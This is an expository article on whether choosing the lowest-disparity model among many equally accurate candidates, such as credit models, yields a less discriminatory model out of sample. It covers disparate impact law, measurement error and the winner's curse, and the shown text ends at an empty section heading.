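# Selecting a less discriminatory model by its validation score: does the result hold out of sample?

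## The question, and the terms needed to answer it

A firm that uses a statistical model to decide who gets a loan, a job interview or an apartment can usually train many models that predict about equally well. Those models may still accept quite different shares of men and women, or of Black and white applicants. The firm can therefore train many models, compare their gaps in acceptance rates between groups on data set aside for the purpose, and use the model with the smallest gap.

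Suppose a lender trains 100 credit models on its records of past loans, and all 100 predict default with similar accuracy. The lender runs each model on a few thousand past applicants whose records it kept out of training, and computes the gap between the approval rates of men and women. It keeps the model with the smallest gap and discards the rest. When new people apply the next month, will the gap among them be as small as the one the lender measured? Will it at least be smaller than it would have been under most of the discarded models? Might one of those models have produced an even smaller gap?

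Each of the 100 is a *candidate model*, and the one the lender keeps is the *selected model*.

### Selection rate and disparity

The models here are classifiers, which sort people into two classes, such as "approve" and "deny". A classifier's *selection rate* for a group is the share of that group it accepts. Its *disparity* is the difference between two groups' selection rates, in percentage points. If a model approves 300 of 500 men and 260 of 500 women, the selection rates are 60% and 52%, and the disparity is 8 points.

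Many other definitions of unfairness in a classifier concern how its errors are distributed across groups. Selection rates matter here because US discrimination law uses them. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) follows the law in calling one model less discriminatory than another when its selection rates differ less across groups. Disparity in selection rates is also easier to measure than accuracy, as *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) points out. A lender can measure it from the model's decisions and the applicants' demographic groups alone. To measure a credit model's accuracy, the lender has to wait, perhaps for years, to see who repays, and it learns this only for the people it lent to.

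A disparity depends on both the model and the people it is measured on. The 8 points above are a *measured disparity*, calculated from those particular 1,000 applicants. Another 1,000 from the same pool might give 6 or 11 points. The model's *true disparity* is its disparity in the whole population from which the data come. The lender never sees this number, but it is the one that matters for future applicants.

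### Three sets of data

The *training set* holds the records from which a learning algorithm builds the model. A model's scores on it are weak evidence of how it will perform on new people. A nearest-neighbor model, which predicts for each applicant whatever happened to the most similar applicant on file, has perfect accuracy on its own training set, because each applicant's closest match there is their own record. Laufer and colleagues give an extreme example, a rule that no lender could use. Given two data sets in which no two applicants are identical, the rule approves exactly those people in the first who repaid, and everybody in the second. It has perfect accuracy on the first set and zero disparity on the second.

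Developers hold two sets of data back from training. They use the *validation set* (some papers call it evaluation data) to compare candidates and choose one. They leave the *test set* alone until they have chosen. For a single model that the lender picked in advance, the two sets would be interchangeable. The disparity measured on either would be off by some amount, too high about as often as too low.

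When a lender chooses the model with the lowest disparity on the validation set, that measurement tends to understate the model's true disparity. Suppose all 100 candidates had the same true disparity, 8 points, but approved somewhat different individuals. Their measured disparities would still vary, perhaps from 5 to 11, because some models' approvals would happen to fall more evenly across the men and women in the validation set. The lender would keep the model that measured 5, but the best forecast of its disparity on new applicants would still be 8. Usually, the lowest measured disparity is low partly because the model is good and partly because the error ran in its favor. The selected model's disparity on a test set doesn't have this bias, because the lender didn't use that result to choose it.

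*Out of sample* means on people whose data played no part in training or choosing the model, such as people in the test data or future applicants. Future applicants may differ from past ones, and then even a perfect measurement on old data would describe the wrong population. That problem affects every model, however the lender chose it. The question about selection arises even when the population stays the same, and is simplest to study under that assumption.

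### Why anyone searches

The practice depends on what researchers call *model multiplicity*, the fact that a given prediction problem almost always has many models with equivalent performance. Models are "equivalent" here if their scores on the measure they were built to maximize, such as accuracy, differ by a margin too small to matter in context. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, the full-length law review version of their argument, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who called it the Rashomon effect in 2001.

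Two equally accurate models can treat groups differently because accuracy counts mistakes without regard to who is affected. If ten men and ten women apply for credit and six in each group are creditworthy, a model that wrongly approves two men and wrongly denies two women makes four mistakes in 20, for an accuracy of 80%. It approves eight men and four women, a disparity of 40 percentage points in approval rates. A second model that makes one mistake of each kind in each group is also 80% accurate, but it approves six men and six women, so the disparity is zero.

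This has limits, because a model that makes few mistakes has few to move around. If the two groups repay at different rates, a model with no mistakes would have a disparity equal to that difference. Black and colleagues acknowledge the limit but think that many models in lending, hiring and housing make enough errors to leave useful room for reducing disparity. As evidence from practice, they cite Upstart, which underwrites loans with machine learning. An independent monitor found alternatives to Upstart's model with less disparate impact and comparable performance, without exploring every stage at which a developer could have made a different choice.

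Developers already produce many candidate models in their search for accuracy by trying different sets of input variables, ways of filling in missing data and settings of the learning algorithm. Black and colleagues recommend that they experiment more widely, record disparity alongside accuracy, and select the least discriminatory of the models that are similarly accurate. The lender with its 100 models is doing this. How much such models differ in practice is an important empirical question.

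### The law behind the search

US law distinguishes disparate treatment, which is deliberate discrimination, from *disparate impact*, where a rule that is neutral on its face harms one group more than another without sufficient reason. The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact in a 1971 employment case, *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* A case traditionally has three steps, which Laufer and colleagues illustrate with a rejected loan applicant. The applicant shows that approval rates differ between men and women. The lender answers that its model serves a legitimate business purpose, such as predicting default. The applicant can still win by producing a *less discriminatory alternative*, a practice that serves the same purpose with less disparate impact. An equally accurate credit model with a smaller gap in approval rates would qualify, so the 99 discarded models are potential evidence.

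Black and colleagues think the last step puts the work on the wrong party. A rejected applicant has neither the lender's data nor its computing power, and may not even be able to show that a disparity exists. The lender has both and routinely compares models. If a less discriminatory model almost always exists, they argue, the useful question is what the lender did to find it. They would therefore require firms to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models before deploying one with disparate effects, both as part of the business justification at the second step and as a separate regulatory duty. They conceded in 2024 that no court had yet addressed such a duty, but they found older support for it. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held that an employer pleading business necessity had to show that no acceptable alternative with less racial impact was available, and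 federal guidelines of 1978 called for employers who validated a hiring test to look for alternatives.

Federal agencies have since retreated from disparate impact. A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in force since July 21, 2026 removed it from the regulation under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Husch Blackwell's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact and "Unfair Discrimination" Enforcement* describes similar retreats at other agencies. Opponents are challenging the credit rule in two lawsuits; Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* covers the second. The doctrine survives in the federal employment statute, under which workers can still sue, as Workforce Bulletin's *The Death of Disparate Impact* (2026) stresses. It also survives in the law of several states, including New Jersey, whose December 2025 rules extend to lending, according to Sheppard Mullin's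 *New Jersey AG Announces Comprehensive Disparate Impact Rules*.

Whatever happens to the legal duty, a search is useful only if the developer can recognize a less discriminatory model after training one. Developers usually use the validation score to do this.

### Three claims about the selected model

"The search found a less discriminatory model" can mean at least three things.

Saying that the result holds out of sample can mean that the selected model is *better than a typical candidate*, with a true disparity below the candidates' average, which is what the lender could expect from picking one of the 100 at random. It can also mean that the model is *the best of those tried*, so none of the other 99 has a lower true disparity. Or it can mean that the disparity is *as low as measured*, so a model with a gap of 4 points on the validation set has a gap of no more than 4 points in the population.

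Three models are enough to pull these apart. Suppose their disparities, in percentage points, are as follows.

| Model | Measured on the validation set | True |
|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 12 |
| B | 7 | 6 |
| C | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 7.3 | 8.3 |

The lender sees only the middle column and selects C. C's true disparity is 7 points, against an average of 8.3 for the three models, so the lender did better than it would have expected to do by picking at random. But B would have been the best choice, with a true disparity of 6. The validation scores also understate C's disparity, which they put at 4 points, and overstate the benefit of the search. They show C beating the average candidate by 3.3 points, when the real advantage is 1.3.

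If C's true disparity in the table were 5, C would be the best of the three candidates, but its score of 4 would still understate its disparity. If it were 10, the lender would have chosen a model with more disparity than the average candidate. That can happen in any single search, even if searching lowers disparity on average over many searches.

People who rely on the result need different claims to be true. A lender deciding whether searches are worth the expense needs the selected model to beat a typical candidate by enough to matter. A lender that reports a disparity of 4 points to its board or a regulator needs that figure to hold out of sample. An applicant whom model C turned down may care most about whether model B was better. None of these claims implies that the selected model is the least discriminatory one possible, since that would also depend on models nobody trained. Black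 and colleagues think a developer can almost certainly find a model that is less discriminatory than its starting point, but that finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

In practice the lender doesn't have the right-hand column, so it can only estimate how likely each claim is to hold. That likelihood depends largely on how much the candidates' true disparities differ compared with the error in measuring them. The ranking will be mostly right if the disparities differ by about ten points and the validation set is accurate to within one, but close to random if they differ by one point and the measurements are off by three.

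## How much candidates differ, and how precisely the difference can be measured

Researchers have used public data sets to measure how much candidates' true disparities differ. A lender can calculate how precisely it can measure those differences. The precision depends mainly on how many people from the smaller group are in the validation set and how often the candidates' decisions about them differ.

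### Where candidates come from

The simplest way to make another candidate is to rerun the training program with a new *random seed*, the number that determines its pseudo-random choices. For a neural network, those choices include the network's starting weights and the order in which the program reads the training records. For a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, they include which records each tree is trained on. A logistic regression has a single best fit to a given set of records, so a new seed produces essentially the same model.

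Changing the training records works for any type of model. Laufer and colleagues drew records at random, with replacement, from the training set until the sample was as large as the original. Each sample repeats some records and leaves out about 37% of the originals, so each retrained model is trained on slightly different data. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, instead made a new split of the data into training and test sets for each model.

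A developer can also change the settings, the input variables or the learning algorithm. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) found that changing both the data and the model's settings produced more variety than training a great many models. Predictions for individuals conflicted almost as much across a small set of models as across a catalogue of roughly two million decision trees. Conflicting predictions don't guarantee that models differ in disparity, though, because reversals among men and among women can cancel out.

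A developer can get many candidate neural networks from a single training run. Training usually takes many passes through the data, called *epochs*, and the developer can save the network after each one. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that measures of group fairness varied about as much between the later epochs of one training run as between separate runs. The fairest of 50 epochs from one run was about as good as the fairest of 50 separately trained networks, and took a fiftieth of the computing.

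All of these methods sample models more or less blindly and then use the validation set to choose one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) distinguishes sampling from listing every equally accurate model, which is generally infeasible, and from searching directly for a model with low disparity. It also warns that a model drawn at random may be much more discriminatory than the least discriminatory one available. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) presents directed search methods for finding the fairest models among those that are equally accurate. The lender with its 100 models is sampling, so its possible gain depends on how much retraining happens to change disparity.

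### How much true disparity varies

The spread in true disparity is hard to measure because a lender sees only measured disparities. Hays and colleagues therefore treated a complete public data set as if it were the whole population. They drew a sample of 3,000 records from it, trained each model on part of that sample, and computed the model's disparity on the complete data set. They trained 5,000 models on each of 45 samples, or 225,000 models for each combination of data set and model type. Their purpose was to test a rule for when to stop searching, but their results are also some of the best evidence on how much candidates differ.

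The experiments use three data sets. Adult is a standard benchmark in which the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Folktables is a collection based on US census surveys, and the task taken from it is to predict who was employed in Alabama in 2018. HMDA holds mortgage applications, in this case from New York in 2017, and the model predicts whether the lender made the loan. The disparity is between white people and everybody else. The table gives the average true disparity in percentage points, with the standard deviation across models in parentheses. Gradient-boosted trees, in the last row, are decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it.

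| Model type | Adult | Folktables | HMDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 9.8 (1.0) | 7.3 (1.5) | 30.0 (2.1) |
| Random forest | 6.0 (1.3) | 3.2 (1.4) | 19.2 (5.2) |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 10.9 (1.3) | 6.3 (1.3) | 19.4 (1.3) |

In seven of the nine combinations, the spread is between 1.0 and 1.5 points. If disparities follow a bell curve with a spread of 1.3, about two thirds of candidates lie within 1.3 points of the average, and two candidates picked at random differ by about 1.5 points. Among 100 candidates, the lowest and highest disparities would typically be 6 or 7 points apart. Hays and colleagues often saw a range of about 20 points, but across far more models than a lender would train. Accuracy varied much less. In almost every combination, the most and least accurate models were less than 5 points apart, so choosing a model with low disparity usually reduced accuracy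 only slightly.

The random forests on HMDA are the exception, with a spread of 5.2 points. Each forest had only ten trees, so chance affects the results more than it would with hundreds of trees. That can't be the whole explanation, because forests of the same size had spreads of 1.3 and 1.4 points on the other two data sets. The random forests on HMDA also had the largest potential loss of accuracy from choosing the lowest-disparity model, about 5 points.

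The averages in the table differ more than the spreads do. On HMDA, switching from logistic regression to a random forest cut average disparity by almost 11 points and slightly raised average accuracy. On Adult, the same switch cut average disparity by 3.8 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.6 points. A lender that only retrains its logistic regression on new samples of data would rarely reduce disparity by as much as either switch did.

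Hays and colleagues also trained each model type with Fairlearn, a toolkit that can limit disparity during training, and set the limit at 20 points. The average disparity changed by less than 3 points in eight of the nine combinations, but the spread rose in all nine, to between 1.9 and 6.7 points. For logistic regression on Adult, the spread rose from 1.0 to 4.6 points. A developer who trains a single model with such a method therefore leaves its disparity more to chance than one who uses ordinary training, and has more to gain from comparing several models.

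There are two reasons to think a real lender's spread would be smaller. First, the published standard deviations pool models from all 45 samples, so they include differences between the samples as well as between models trained on the same one. A lender has one data set, so it would see only the differences between models trained on the same data. Second, 3,000 records is very few for credit modelling. Hays and colleagues point out that credit data sets often hold hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and they expect models trained on more data to vary less. But a larger data set also provides a larger validation set, which reduces measurement noise, so the candidates may be no harder to rank.

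### Why retraining changes group outcomes

Learning algorithms are usually designed to maximize accuracy, so two training runs need not produce the same disparity. To find the source of this variation in neural networks, Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same starting weights but different data orders, and 50 with different starting weights but the same data order. They tracked each network's gap in selection rates between men and women over the later epochs. The gaps had an average correlation of 0.96 between runs with the same data order, but the correlation was 0.03 between runs that shared only their starting weights.

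Data order matters because a network adjusts its weights after each small batch of records, and the most recent batches have a disproportionate influence. When Ganesh and colleagues took networks with very different training histories and trained them a little further on the same sequence of batches, the networks' fairness scores converged. The effect is strongest for groups with few examples in the training data, whose predictions are less stable. In a task of predicting high incomes, women with high incomes were the rarest category, and the share of them whose prediction changed at least once during the later epochs was nearly twice that of any other category.

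Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, tested whether measurement error could explain these differences between training runs in speech recognition. They fine-tuned a speech model with six different seeds and, for each, divided the error rate for the accent group with the worst results by the rate for the group with the best. They then enlarged the test set from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. This made the confidence interval for a single model's ratio nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. If measurement error had caused the differences between seeds, they would have shrunk along with the interval.

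But much of this spread would disappear if the candidates had to be equally accurate. The accent ratio was closely correlated with the overall error rate on the same kind of speech (0.94), so the less fair models were largely the less accurate ones. Ethnicity was a better example, because 81% of the variance between seeds remained after Ginjala and colleagues adjusted for overall accuracy. Training on about twice as much speech, and more varied speech, reduced the effect of the seed but did not eliminate it.

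Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. Jordan trained 60,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds and split the test images into two halves. The quarter of networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second, so picking the seed with the best test score would have been almost useless. The networks' test accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, close to the 0.145 expected if they had no real differences in quality and made their errors independently from image to image.

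The two results are compatible. Jordan found large, genuine differences between seeds when training was unstable or when the test images came from a different source than the training images. The second condition applied to Ginjala and colleagues' model, which was trained on audiobook recordings and tested on a much wider variety of speakers. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six seeds' error rates differed by only 0.04 points. Jordan's networks were also all trained to maximize accuracy, the measure on which they were compared. Disparity can vary more, as the results of Hays and colleagues confirm, but a difference in scores doesn't by itself show that a lender's candidates really differ.

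Jordan also proved that the variance in accuracy between models on a finite test set is, on average, at least as large as their true variance. The same reasoning applies to disparity. A lender that measures disparities ranging from 3 to 11 points will therefore tend to overestimate how much its candidates differ, unless it knows how much of that range is noise.

### The error in one model's disparity

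Take a single model that the lender chose in advance, and suppose it would approve a share p₁ of all men in the population and p₂ of all women. The validation set contains m₁ men and m₂ women, drawn at random. Count each approval as 1 and each denial as 0. Among men, these numbers have a variance of p₁(1 − p₁), and the average of m₁ of them has a variance of p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁. The same holds for women. Because the men and women in the sample are different people, the errors in the two selection rates are independent, so their variances add. The typical error in the disparity, its *standard error*, is the square root of the total:

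standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/m₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/m₂ ]

For a model that approves 60% of men and 52% of women, with 500 of each in the validation set, the standard error of the measured disparity is 3.1 percentage points. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the true value, so a true disparity of 8 points could easily be measured as anything from 2 to 14.

Most of this error comes from the smaller group. If the 1,000 people are 900 men and 100 women, the standard error rises to 5.3 points, and the women account for about 90% of the variance. Adding another 900 men would reduce the error only to 5.1 points, and no number of additional men could bring it below 5.0. Adding 100 women instead would reduce it to 3.9. A lender whose applicants mostly belong to one group can therefore have a large validation set and still measure disparity imprecisely.

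Panero, Wit and Scutari (2026) write in *The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* that researchers still mostly look for a single model with a good balance of accuracy and fairness and rarely quantify the uncertainty around it. *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?* (2020) had already given a method for putting a confidence interval around a group disparity, and the interval widens as the sample shrinks. Agrawal, Pfisterer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Debiasing classifiers* that methods for reducing bias often failed on new data and sometimes made disparities worse. They attributed this to variance in the estimates and called for much more extensive cross-validation than was usual.

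### Comparing two models on the same people

Choosing between models requires less precision than this formula suggests, because errors in the measured disparities can change the ranking only when they affect some models more than others. Suppose the men in the validation set happen to be unusually creditworthy. Every sensible model will approve more of them than it would in the population, so all the measured disparities will be too high by a similar amount, but the ranking of the models will hardly change.

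We can find the size of those errors by comparing models A and B person by person. Each person scores +1 if only A approves them, −1 if only B does, and 0 if the two models agree. The average score among men is A's selection rate for men minus B's, and likewise for women. The men's average minus the women's average is A's disparity minus B's.

Let q₁ be the share of men on whom the models disagree. The square of a man's score is 1 if the models disagree about him and 0 otherwise, so the average square is q₁. The variance of the scores is q₁ minus the square of their average, and that square is tiny when the two models approve similar shares of men. If they disagree on 10% of men and their selection rates for men differ by 2 points, the variance is 0.1 − 0.0004, which is close enough to 0.1. With the same approximation for women, the error in the difference between the two disparities is

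error of the difference ≈ √( q₁/m₁ + q₂/m₂ )

The approval rates have dropped out. People whom both models approve, or both deny, add nothing to the error.

A lender can find q₁ and q₂ by comparing the models' decisions, without knowing who repaid. It can also guess them in advance with a rule of thumb. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two neural networks trained on the same data with different seeds disagree on about as many cases as each gets wrong, or slightly fewer, so models with 90% accuracy would disagree about roughly 10% of people. The paper studied image classifiers that fitted their training data almost perfectly. Simpler models such as logistic regression may disagree with their retrained copies much less. The rule also applies to the population as a whole, and the results of Ganesh and colleagues suggest that disagreement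 will be higher in groups with fewer training examples.

Suppose the models disagree on 10% of each group, and the validation set has the same number of people, m, from each. The error of the difference is then √(0.2/m). For an error of 3 points, the lender needs about 220 people per group. For an error of 1 point it needs 2,000, because cutting the error to a third takes nine times as many people. If it instead tested each model on a separate sample of 2,000 people per group, the error would be 2.2 points.

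The table shows how this affects the ranking of two models if the errors follow a bell curve, which is a reasonable assumption for samples of this size.

| True difference in disparity | Chance of ranking the two correctly, 220 people per group | Chance with 2,000 per group | People per group for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 57% | 69% | 21,600 |
| 1 point | 63% | 84% | 5,400 |
| 2 points | 75% | 98% | 1,350 |
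| 5 points | 95% | over 99.9% | 220 |

In the top row, the true difference between the models is half a point. For a 95% chance of ranking them correctly, that difference must be at least 1.645 times the standard error, so the standard error can be at most 0.30 points. This takes about 21,600 people from each group. Half a point is about the average gap between the best and second-best of 100 candidates when the spread is 1.3 points. Telling a good candidate from a poor one takes much less data than telling the best from the second-best.

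Unequal group sizes also make the difference harder to measure. With 1,000 people from each group, the error is 1.4 points. With 1,800 from one group and 200 from the other, it is 2.4 points, and it rises to 3.2 if the models disagree on 20% of the smaller group. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) compared two classifiers by repeatedly sampling from the same 1,000 legal documents, and found no consistent difference in their disparities. But the protected group had only 136 or 59 documents, depending on how the researchers identified ethnicity. If two classifiers disagree on 10% of a group of 59, that group alone gives the comparison an error of about 4 points, so the study could easily have missed a difference of 2 or 3 points.

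The error in comparing two models includes noise from both, so the measurement noise in one candidate's score is that error divided by √2. This is about 0.7 points with 2,000 people per group and 2.1 points with 220. How much a lender gains by choosing the lowest score depends on how this noise compares with the spread among candidates. At 0.7 points, the noise is smaller than the spread in every combination that Hays and colleagues studied. At 2.1 points, it matches or exceeds the spread in all of them except random forests on HMDA.

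The lender can use the same figure to estimate the spread in its own candidates' true disparities. If their measured disparities have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7, subtracting the noise variance leaves 1.5² − 0.7², or about 1.8. The estimated spread is the square root of that, 1.3 points.

This all depends on scoring every candidate on the same people, as Laufer and colleagues did. Hays and colleagues tested each model on the part of the sample it hadn't trained on, which was different for each model. The test sets overlapped, so some of the shared error would still cancel, but a model could also score well because its test set was easy. A lender that wants to rank its candidates should score them all on one validation set that none of them trained on.

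### When disparities are close to zero

The arithmetic so far treats disparity as a signed number, positive if the model approves more men and negative if it approves more women. A lender that wants neither group disadvantaged will look only at the size of the gap. Ignoring the sign makes no difference when every candidate clearly favors the same group, but it distorts the measurements when the gap is near zero.

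Suppose a model's true disparity is zero and the standard error is 3 points. The measurements scatter evenly around zero, but their absolute values average 2.4 points, so a model with no disparity will look slightly discriminatory on almost any finite sample. At a true disparity of 3 points, the average absolute value is 3.5, and at 8 points the upward bias is negligible. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, prove that several common summaries of group differences are too high on average for the same reason, and show that the bias is worst when some groups are small. After they corrected for this bias on the Adult data, differences between groups that had seemed statistically significant no longer were.

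The bias also makes the models harder to rank by disparity. With a standard error of 3 points, the measured disparity averages 2.4 points for a model with a true disparity of zero and 2.9 points for one with a true disparity of 2 points. The true difference of 2 points becomes an average measured difference of half a point.

Errors common to all the candidates no longer cancel either. Suppose the women in the validation set are unusually creditworthy, which lowers every model's signed disparity by 3 points. A model with a true disparity of zero is then measured at −3, and one with a true disparity of 3 is measured at zero, so ranking by the size of the gap selects the worse model. Keeping the signs would preserve the order, but choosing the lowest signed number would reward a model for favoring women by a wide margin. Among the combinations that Hays and colleagues studied, random forests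 on Folktables come closest to this problem, with an average disparity of 3.2 points and a spread of 1.4. A lender whose search works well may run into it because its best candidates have disparities close to zero.

### The accuracy filter is noisy too

Before comparing disparities, the lender discards candidates that aren't accurate enough. Hays and colleagues suggest setting an accuracy threshold and retraining until a model passes. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) uses another common rule, which is to keep every model whose error rate on a test set is within a chosen tolerance of a reference model's. Either way, the lender measures accuracy on a finite number of people, so some models will pass or fail by luck.

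In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each of 20 combinations of medical imaging task and network design. The models in each set differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. Accuracy within a set varied by as much as 16 points, but only two of the 1,000 models were less accurate than the best model in their set by a statistically significant margin. Validation accuracy was a poor guide to test accuracy, and many models that did well on one set of data did badly on the other.

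When two yes-or-no classifiers disagree about a person, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on 10% of people, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is √(0.1/m), where m is now the total number of people. That is 0.5 percentage points with 4,000 people and 1.5 with 440. If a lender keeps only candidates whose measured accuracy is at most 1 point below its current model's, a candidate that is truly 2 points less accurate has about a 2% chance of passing with 4,000 people and about a 25% chance with 440. With 440 people, a candidate exactly as accurate as the current model also has about a 25% chance of failing. A credit lender will often have closer to 440 people than 4,000, because it knows the outcomes only for people it lent to.

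Wrongly keeping a candidate that isn't accurate enough can matter, because the lender then picks the model with the lowest disparity among those that passed the accuracy check. If less accurate models tend to have less disparity, as among the random forests on HMDA, the lender will tend to pick a model that only seemed accurate enough. Wrongly discarding a good candidate usually does little harm if the lender can train more.

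Replacing the fixed tolerance with a test of statistical significance creates a different problem. The fewer people in the test set, the harder it is to show that any model is worse, so more models pass. Models whose measured accuracies differed by up to 16 points could all count as equally valid for this reason. A lender with little data could therefore treat almost all its candidates as equivalent, including some that would lose it money.

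## What choosing the lowest score gains on average

A lender's gain from keeping the lowest-scoring candidate depends on how many candidates it tried, how much their true disparities differ, and how noisy the scores are. A simple statistical model combines these three factors in one formula.

### Signal and noise

Suppose that each candidate's score has two parts:

measured disparity = true disparity + noise

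The true disparities follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, the spread. The noise is also normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Each candidate's noise is independent of its true disparity and of the other candidates' noise. The model leaves out errors common to all the candidates.

Since the two parts are independent, their variances add, and the variance of the scores is s² + σ². The share of it that comes from true differences is the *reliability* of the scores:

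R = s² / (s² + σ²)

R is 1 if the validation set measures every candidate perfectly, and 0 if the candidates have identical true disparities, because the ranking is then due to chance. With a spread of 1 point, R is 0.5 when the noise is also 1 point and 0.1 when the noise is 3 points.

A lender can estimate R from the same figures it uses to estimate the spread. If the measured disparities have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.7 points, R is 1 − 0.7²/1.5², or 0.78.

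### How far the lowest score is from the average

Let a(n) be the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the distribution is symmetric, the smallest draw averages −a(n). No exact general formula for a(n) exists, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists numerical values, including 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for 100. For 1,000 draws, a(n) is 3.24, in line with the 3.2 that SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) obtained by simulating 5,000 such samples.

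The lender's scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + σ²), which is the same as s/√R. The lowest of n scores is therefore below the average score by

apparent gain = a(n) × s / √R

Only part of this is real. Take a candidate that scored 4 points below average when R is 0.5. True differences account for half the variance in the scores, and with normal distributions they also account for half of any one candidate's distance from the average. The best estimate is that this candidate's true disparity is 2 points below average and that luck supplied the other 2. Being the lowest of 100 doesn't change the estimate, because the other candidates' scores carry no information about this one's luck. So the average reduction in true disparity is R times the apparent gain:

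true gain = a(n) × s × √R

A lender that knew the candidates' true disparities would pick the best one and gain a(n) × s on average. A lender that chooses by validation score gets √R times that gain. When R is 0.5, half the apparent gain is real, but the lender still gets 71% of the gain from a perfect choice. When R is 0.1, the figures are 10% and 32%.

The table gives the average gains in percentage points when the spread is 1 point.

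| Candidates | Ideal gain | Apparent gain, noise of 1 | True gain, noise of 1 | Apparent gain, noise of 3 | True gain, noise of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |

Noisier data tends to lower the selected model's measured disparity but raise its true disparity. Suppose the 100 candidates have an average disparity of 12 points. With noise of 1 point, the selected model will typically have a measured disparity of about 8.5 and a true disparity of about 10.2. With noise of 3 points, the measured disparity will be about 4.1 and the true disparity about 11.2. A lender that saw only the scores would wrongly conclude that the second search reduced disparity more.

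### How often the selected model beats a random one

These gains are averages over many searches, and a lender usually runs one. Even when the lender knows a candidate's score, the candidate's true disparity is uncertain, with a standard deviation of s√(1 − R). That is 0.71 points when the noise is 1 point and 0.95 when it is 3, compared with 1 point for a candidate drawn at random. The lowest score also varies a little from search to search.

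With 100 candidates and noise of 1 point, the selected model's true disparity is on average 1.77 points lower than a random candidate's, and the difference has a standard deviation of about 1.26. The selected model therefore has the lower true disparity about 92% of the time, compared with 50% for a model picked at random. With noise of 3 points, the average difference is 0.79 points with a standard deviation of 1.39, and the selected model has the lower true disparity about 72% of the time.

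The selected model is more likely to beat the candidates' average than to beat one random candidate, because the average doesn't vary. It is less discriminatory than the average candidate in about 99% of searches with the lower noise and 80% with the higher, where noise makes up nine tenths of the variation in scores. In the remaining fifth of the higher-noise searches, it is more discriminatory than the average candidate, and the lender can't tell from the validation scores which kind of search it has run. The selected model is much less likely to be the best of the 100.

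### The winner's curse

If the lender measured its selected model again on new people, the score would usually be closer to the candidates' average. This is called *regression to the mean*. When a model is picked for an extreme score, its next score tends to be less extreme.

The amount by which a winner's score overstates its quality is called the *winner's curse*, a term from auctions. When several oil companies bid for the same drilling rights, each relying on its own survey, the company with the most optimistic survey tends to win and pay too much. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the same problem occurs without rival bidders. Anyone who estimates the value of several options and picks the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. In one of the paper's examples, three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates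 have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so that is the expected disappointment. A lender choosing among three equally discriminatory models is in the same position.

The idea is old and keeps reappearing. *The Optimizer's Curse*, by Smith and Winkler, cites a 1971 paper on competitive bidding by Capen, Clapp and Campbell in a petroleum journal. In a 2026 blog post, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, a statistician describes helping to publish a similar analysis a year after Smith and Winkler's, which was cited three times in 20 years. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) explains that the effect arises because people are more likely to select an option when they have overestimated it. The paper applies this to job-training programs that policy makers choose by estimated effects on earnings.

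Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, apply the idea to developers who choose among machine-learning models, and note that the bias is worst when many candidates are close competitors. In Smith and Winkler's simulation, the expected disappointment also fell as the options' true values moved further apart. This pattern remained after they corrected an error in the simulation that had produced wrong figures (2007).

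The lender's formula behaves in the same way. The winner's curse is the apparent gain minus the true gain. With 100 candidates, a spread of 1 point and noise of 3 points, it is 7.1 points. If the spread rises to 6 points and the noise stays the same, the winner's curse falls to 3.4 points. Hays and colleagues expect the effect to matter most when data are scarce, and warn that the model with the best score could then do much worse out of sample.

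It still makes sense to choose the candidate with the lowest score, because it also has the lowest expected true disparity as long as all the scores are equally noisy. Corrections for the winner's curse give a more accurate estimate of the selected model's disparity, but they don't make the model less discriminatory.

### More candidates or more data

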